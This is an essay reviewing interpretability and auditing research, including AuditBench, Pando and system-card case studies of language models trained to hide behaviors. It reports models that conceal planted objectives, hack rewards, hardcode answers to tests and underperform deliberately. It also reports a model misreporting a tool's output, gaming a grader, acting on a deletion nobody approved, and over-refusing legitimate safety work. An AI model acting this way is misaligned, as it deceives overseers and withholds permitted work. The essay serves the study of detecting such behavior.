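Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained language models to have one of 14 hidden behaviors and to avoid confessing them. One of the behaviors is steering conversations towards an emotional bond, so that the user becomes attached to the model. The standard tasks come with four things that make a circuit search possible, and this objective lacks all of them:

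| | IOI | Steering users towards attachment | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known behavior | Naming the person who receives the object | The auditor doesn't know what to look for | None; someone has to find the behavior first |
| One-token answer | "Mary" | Warm phrases scattered over several replies | A comparison of two whole replies, or a forced choice |
| Matched corrupted prompt | Change one name | No single word switches the behavior off | The same prompt in an earlier version of the model |
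| Reliable occurrence | Right name above wrong name on 99.3 percent of prompts | Some conversations show it and others don't | Prompts on which the behavior appears |

To compare whole replies, a researcher could write a warm one and a neutral one and compute

score = ln p(warm reply) − ln p(neutral reply),

where p is the probability that the model assigns to the reply after the same prompt. Each logarithm is a sum with one term per token, so unrelated wording also affects the score. Suppose the phrases about attachment contribute 2 to the difference, and a rare word in the neutral reply contributes another 6. Three-quarters of the score then has nothing to do with attachment. The two replies should therefore differ in as few words as possible.

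A forced choice avoids this problem. The researcher could ask the model whether a lonely user should phone a friend or keep chatting, with A and B as the only answers. But a model that has learned to hide a behavior may answer a direct question differently from how it acts in a long conversation. The search might also find mostly the circuit for picking a letter.

Instead of using a corrupted prompt, the researcher could run the same prompt through the model as it was before the behavior was planted, and patch those activations into the later version. This works less well for an objective that emerged during ordinary training, because an earlier version would differ in many other ways. If the researcher selects only the conversations where the behavior appears, say 100 of 500, the resulting circuit may also leave out whatever suppresses the behavior in the other 400.

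Some hidden behaviors fit the standard format well once someone knows about them. In another AuditBench behavior, contextual optimism, the model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treats everyone else normally. A corrupted prompt could change the user's employer, and asking for a rating would produce a short answer. But it is hard to discover that the employer matters. An auditing agent that could only chat with the model rarely discovered this, and none of the tools that read the model's activations helped. Having the model write the *user's* messages did help. Many of the invented users claimed to work at Anthropic, which led the agent to test how the model treats people from different companies.

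Circuit discovery starts from a known behavior, so its benchmarks don't test the hardest step in an audit, which is finding the behavior. They could still be relevant to the next step, finding out what causes the behavior.

### Auditing games and AuditBench

In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic described an auditing game. They trained a model to pursue a reward-hacking objective (exploiting flaws in the scoring used to train it), then trained it to conceal this. Four teams of researchers investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. This shows that a blind audit can succeed, but four teams and one model are too few to rank tools, and nobody who has learned the objective can play the game again.

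AuditBench replaces the human teams with an agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, so that researchers can repeat the game. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each of the 14 behaviors in Llama 3.3 70B in four ways, which gave 56 models. They trained half the models on conversations that demonstrate the behavior and half on documents that describe it. Within each half, they used either a milder or a stronger kind of training against confessing the behavior. The agent investigates a model and submits ten guesses, and it succeeds if any of them correctly describes the planted behavior. It investigated every model 16 times with each tool.

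| Tool, in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Continuing raw text, with a second model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a second model's help | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of a reply, with a second model's help | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

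The three best tools need only the model's text output. Without the second model, these tools did no better than ordinary chat. Text continuation may also have succeeded partly because of how the behaviors were planted, since it worked best on the models that had learned the behaviors from documents.

The five white-box tools, which read or change activations, were sparse autoencoders, the logit lens, activation oracles and two kinds of steering. An activation oracle is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. On models trained on documents, with the milder training against confession, the average success rate was 46.9 percent with these tools and 40.2 percent with chat alone. The tools made almost no difference on the corresponding models trained on conversations. With the stronger training against confession, they lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage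 points.

AuditBench did not include circuit discovery among its tools, so it does not directly test whether finding circuits would help an auditor. It does show how a tool can find the right evidence and still not help. On models that hardcode answers to impossible programming tests, the sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. An agent might also fail to use a discovered circuit, since a list of edges needs more interpretation than a feature with a readable label.

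The results do not justify working only from a model's text in every case. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 auditing game by Taylor and colleagues in which text access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperform.

### Circuit tracing on planted decision rules

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested a circuit method. They fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, each to follow a different random rule. In one scenario, the model sees ten facts about a car, such as its color and horsepower, and answers whether to buy it. The rule depends on one to four of these facts. A third of the models also learned to explain their rule truthfully, a third learned to give a false explanation based on unrelated facts, and the rest learned no explanations.

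This is closer to the standard tasks than AuditBench is, because the answer is a yes or no and the models follow their rules reliably. The auditor knows which decision to study and has to discover the rule behind it. GPT-5.1 sees ten inputs with the model's answers, plus one tool's output, and writes down a rule. GPT-4.1 then applies this rule to 90 other inputs. These are the percentages of the model's answers that it predicted correctly:

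| Tool | No explanations | True explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Asking the model to explain | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching (RelP) | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Plain gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| Search over decision trees | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

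Circuit tracing, which builds attribution graphs from interpretable features, gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues write that every tool outside the gradient family stayed within about one point of the agent with no tool. But circuit tracing scored 1.7 points lower than that agent when the models had no explanations and 2.3 points lower when they had true ones. Each average has a margin of error of more than two points, so this is weak evidence that the graphs hurt performance.

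Among the tools that use the model's internals, RelP helped the agent most. Jafari and colleagues introduced it in 2025 as a method for discovering circuits, but here it scored only the ten input facts, not edges. Its success is therefore stronger evidence for its way of estimating importance than for the usefulness of circuits. The advantage is clearer when the score ignores explanations and counts only whether the agent named the right facts. The agent's F1 was then 78.4 percent with RelP, compared with 61.6 percent with no tool and 60.2 percent with circuit tracing.

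The short program in the last row looks for decision trees consistent with the ten examples, and it does nearly as well as RelP without any access to the model's internals. But it uses the fact that the rule is a decision tree, which an auditor of a real model would not know.

*Pando* also includes a proof of why the explanations matter. Let Y be the model's answer to a new input X, D the ten examples, V the model's explanation and W the tool's output. The best possible gain in accuracy from adding W is at most

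√(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X)),

where I measures how much W reveals about Y beyond what the examples, the explanation and the input already reveal. If a truthful explanation gives the whole rule, I is zero and no tool can help. A gain of five percentage points requires I to be at least 2 × 0.05² = 0.005 nats, the unit of information for natural logarithms. An interpretability tool that seems to help in an audit may therefore only be recovering what a well-chosen question would have revealed.

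The reason circuit tracing did badly is less clear. It used features from an existing collection, which may lack good features for rules the models learned later. The agent may also have struggled to use the graphs, and Zhong and colleagues suggest improving how an agent receives them. They gave Claude Code about 25 hours to improve the agent, and it tried 78 versions. The best version beat RelP by only one to two points and used no new kind of signal.

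### How the planting changes the result

In all these models, researchers know the planted behavior but not the circuit that produces it. They can therefore check whether an auditor found the right rule, but not whether a proposed circuit has the correct edges. InterpBench's circuits are known, but its behaviors are of no interest in themselves.

The planting can also damage a model. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) compared 80 of the Pando models with the original Gemma. On a test of general conversation, the models achieved 85.7 percent of the original's score. They got only 46.7 percent of the maximum score for naturalness, which fell the more often a language model could tell their written reasoning from the original's. One likely reason is that many of the models had learned to output a single "yes" or "no".

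The researchers then retrained the models on pairs of better and worse answers, which did much less damage. The logit lens improved most at revealing the rule on the models whose general abilities recovered most. Changes in ability and naturalness together accounted for about a quarter of the variation in this improvement. In a different collection of 19 models, the logit lens again worked better on those that had stayed closer to their originals, with a rank correlation of 0.76 for general knowledge.

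These are correlations, so something else about the training could explain them. They still weaken the conclusion that a tool which fails on Pando would fail on an ordinary model. Wang, Bau and Wallace suggest repairing a damaged model by averaging its weights with the original's:

new weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × trained weights.

The planted behavior is at full strength at q = 1 and gone at q = 0. A researcher can look for a value in between that keeps the behavior and restores most of the lost ability.

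Conversely, fine-tuning a model on a narrow behavior can make that behavior too easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Minder and colleagues showing that such training changes a small, readable part of the model's representations. An objective that a model acquired gradually might be spread more widely across them. The training recipe for a planted behavior affects which tools seem to work, much as the choice of ablation does for circuits.

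### Attribution graphs on safety questions

The attribution graphs that Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues published in 2025 include several cases related to safety. In one, the prompt gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a math problem it could not compute and suggested an answer. The graph showed the model working backwards from the suggestion to choose an intermediate step that would lead to it, while the written reasoning looked like a normal calculation. In another, features for specific kinds of danger fed into a more general feature for harmful requests, which led to a refusal. The researchers also traced features related to a hidden goal in a model that Anthropic had deliberately trained to have one. This shows that graphs can help explain a known objective, which is easier than finding an unknown one.

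By 2026, Anthropic was using the method before releasing a model. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, describes a case in which a tool returned 492 for a problem whose answer was 491, and the model misreported the output as 491. Features related to deception were active, so the researchers considered whether the model meant to deceive.

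An attribution graph pointed to a different cause. The model had already worked out 491 while reading the question. When it wrote its reply, the pathway promoting this earlier answer was stronger than the one promoting the tool's answer. Deception features became active after the model gave the number, and an activation oracle described the reply as deceptive. Anthropic concluded that the model had not set out to deceive but recognized afterward that its report was misleading.

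Here a causal graph separated what produced the answer from what came afterwards, which a list of active features could not do. But this is one episode, and Anthropic's account includes no experiment that suppressed the earlier calculation to see whether the model would then report 492.

The case also resembles the standard tasks. The behavior is known, the answer is short, and a matched prompt could have the tool return 491 instead of 492. A researcher could run the model on many such problems and search for the components that make it give its own answer instead of the tool's. As with "Mary" and "John" in IOI, the question would be why the model copies one of two candidates in its context. Methods tested on IOI might therefore be useful here, once an audit has narrowed a vague worry about honesty to a reproducible choice between two answers.

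A feature being active during a refusal doesn't prove that it caused the refusal. Earlier Claude models refused about 60 percent of a set of legitimate requests for help with AI safety research, and Opus 4.6 refused 14 percent. On the requests Opus 4.6 still refused, features for harmful content and manipulation were active, which fits Anthropic's explanation that the model reacted to phrases common in attempts at misuse.

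### Which tools the system cards report

For Opus 4.6, Anthropic lists sparse autoencoder features, attribution graphs and activation oracles among its recurring methods. Attribution graphs are circuit discovery in a broad sense, since they trace a causal path through a model. The list does not include the kind of search over attention heads and MLP layers that IOI, InterpBench and MIB test.

Anthropic's *System Card* (July 2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a different approach for studying the model's internals. The main tool is a natural language autoencoder, which translates the activations at each token into a short description. An agent based on Claude read these descriptions for transcripts that other monitors had flagged, and looked for descriptions that didn't match the model's stated reasoning. In one transcript, the model counted the same receipt twice in an expense audit. Its visible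 reasoning did not mention a grader, but the descriptions included "maybe the grader is lenient". In another, the descriptions suggested that the model believed a user had approved a forbidden deletion, although no user had.

That section doesn't mention attribution graphs, but this isn't evidence that Anthropic has abandoned them. Using a natural language autoencoder makes sense for the job because it can be run over large numbers of transcripts to find something suspicious, whereas an attribution graph explains a single output that someone has already chosen.

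A fluent text description of a model's activations may be wrong, and known circuits are one way to test for this. In the InterpBench model that computes the share of x's, a description of the first MLP layer's output should mention which tokens are x's. Anthropic's tool would have to be retrained for such a small model, so this would test the general technique, not the version used on Opus 5.

### The case for simple tasks, premise by premise

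The main argument for the benchmarks is that researchers should start with simple settings, because only those have known answers, and a method that fails where the answer is known doesn't deserve trust where it is unknown. The Tracr and InterpBench papers both rely on versions of this argument.

A method can fail because of how the test was built, which is a problem for the first premise. ACDC did badly on compiled models mostly because the answer key was based on a different ablation from the one ACDC used. EAP came last on InterpBench, whose models have unusually small gradients, but did well on language tasks. In *Pando*, circuit tracing may have failed because it used features learned before the models acquired their rules. A failure is strong evidence against a method only if the cause of the failure would also be present in the model that people care about.

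Suppose that 50 of 100 methods would be useful in a real audit, and that 35 of those 50 pass a simple benchmark, as do 20 of the other 50. A method that passes then has a 64 percent chance (35/55) of being useful, and one that fails has a 33 percent chance (15/45). If all 50 useful methods passed, a failure would rule a method out. Nobody has measured these rates for circuit discovery, because hardly any of its methods have been tested both on a simple benchmark and in a real audit.

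Gradient methods lead on MIB, and they were also the only white-box tools that gave consistent gains in *Pando*. This agreement is encouraging, but it could be a coincidence, because MIB scores edges and *Pando* scores guesses about a rule.

The second premise is true of circuits but out of date for behaviors, since AuditBench has 56 models with known behaviors, each with 70 billion parameters. Researchers can use these models to test an auditing tool without knowing any of the correct circuit edges. They can't use AuditBench to check whether a tool reveals the correct mechanism, but they can still use a small model with a known circuit for that.

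The conclusion now rests mostly on simple tests needing less compute. AuditBench required 56 × 16 × 13 = 11,648 investigations (the 13 are the 12 tools and ordinary chat). Each lasted until the agent had written 25,000 tokens, for a total of about 290 million tokens before counting the tools' output. EAP can score every edge of GPT-2 small in under a minute. Using simple tests to find bugs and discard broken methods is sensible, and Sheshadri and colleagues did something similar when they developed their tools on quick tests of whether the output contained a useful clue. Some tools that passed those tests then failed to help the agent, so simple tests can come first but don't replace harder ones.

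### Critics of toy problems

In a 2022 survey, Tilman Räuker, Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that researchers too often demonstrate interpretability methods on toy problems and too rarely show that the methods help with something an engineer needs. Casper repeated the criticism in a series of posts the following year. The standard tasks are open to this criticism. People could guess the algorithm for IOI before they looked inside the model, which makes the mechanism much easier to recognize. Coming up with the right hypothesis is a large part of the work of finding a hidden objective.

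Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) report in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a related conclusion from its own experience and has moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models. The team now picks problems that seem important for the safety of advanced AI and measures its progress on proxy tasks that stand in for those problems. It tries simple techniques first, such as prompting, steering and probing, and develops more complex ones only if these fail.

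In a talk titled *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) used the example of Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, which can make it behave better than it otherwise would. Simple steering of the activations worked better on this problem than more complex methods. Introducing an interview with Nanda, Wiblin summarizes Nanda's view that the most ambitious vision of the field is probably dead.

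One reply is that proxy tasks can go wrong in the same way as toy ones. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, which broadly supports the change of direction, warns of Goodhart's law: the harder people optimize a measure, the less it tends to reflect what they wanted. The warning is fair, but it applies at least as much to faithfulness on IOI. A proxy task does have a stated connection to a safety problem, so people can check whether that connection still holds.

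*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that focusing on a measure draws researchers away from understanding. Its example is the natural language autoencoder, which can describe thoughts the monitored model didn't have and doesn't let a researcher trace which part of an activation led to the description. This is a stronger argument for circuits, because an auditor who can't trace a description back to the computation has few ways to tell whether the description is made up. It supports having some methods that researchers have checked against known mechanisms, but it doesn't show that the mechanisms in the current benchmarks are similar enough to the ones that matter for safety.

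Another response, from a commenter in the Alignment Forum discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, is that nobody can say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will be useful. The commenter gives Newton and Darwin as examples. This argument may support funding basic research on neural networks, but it gives little reason to keep testing methods on IOI in particular, since it would equally justify studying almost any other basic question.

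In a retrospective on his website, Gupta, who helped build InterpBench, answers the question of whether it was useful with "Not really." His reasons are mostly about scale. Getting the training to work even on compiled programs took too long, and the researchers would have had to add superposition artificially. The number of possible interventions also grows exponentially with the number of components. A model with 30 components has about a billion sets of components to patch, and one with GPT-2 small's 156 heads and MLP layers has about 9 × 10⁴⁶. He calls activation-based circuit discovery "doomed" now that there are reasoning models and large groups of agents.

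Gupta's case against scaling up InterpBench is convincing, although researchers can sample sets of components instead of trying them all, as his own team later did. But he goes too far in calling the project "completely useless". Without a known circuit from InterpBench, Geng and colleagues would have found it much harder to expose the problem with zero ablation. The project therefore contributed to the study of methods, though Gupta may have hoped it would contribute to safety.

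### Whether available benchmarks steer research

Another criticism is that benchmarks influence which problems people study. This could plausibly happen because a researcher with a new discovery method can test it on IOI in an afternoon, but would need weeks to plant a behavior in a model or write matched prompts for a new behavior. Reviewers can also compare a result on IOI with earlier results. Over time, methods that need short answers and matched prompts would get more attention than methods for behaviors that lack them.

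The evidence that researchers give up safety problems for lack of a benchmark is indirect. The long use of the standard tasks shows that researchers test methods on whatever tasks are available, but not that anyone gave up a safety problem because it had no benchmark. Simple tasks may be popular because people can solve them, which is also why they became benchmarks.

Some researchers have moved from the standard tasks to other subjects. Arthur Conmy, who helped develop ACDC, co-wrote both *AuditBench* and *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Bilal Chughtai, who helped show how much faithfulness scores depend on the ablation, also co-wrote the second paper. Their years of work on the standard tasks may have prompted the change.

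*Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that pragmatic interpretability occupies the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers, while Wiblin puts the number of people in mechanistic interpretability in the hundreds. These rough figures suggest that pragmatic work is a minority of the field, but the two sources may count different people, and neither gives researchers' reasons for choosing their problems. Better evidence would come from asking researchers which problems they had considered and dropped, or from checking whether work on a behavior increases after someone publishes prompts for it. The release of MIB in 2025 makes the second check possible, because it added multiple-choice and science questions to the tasks researchers already had.
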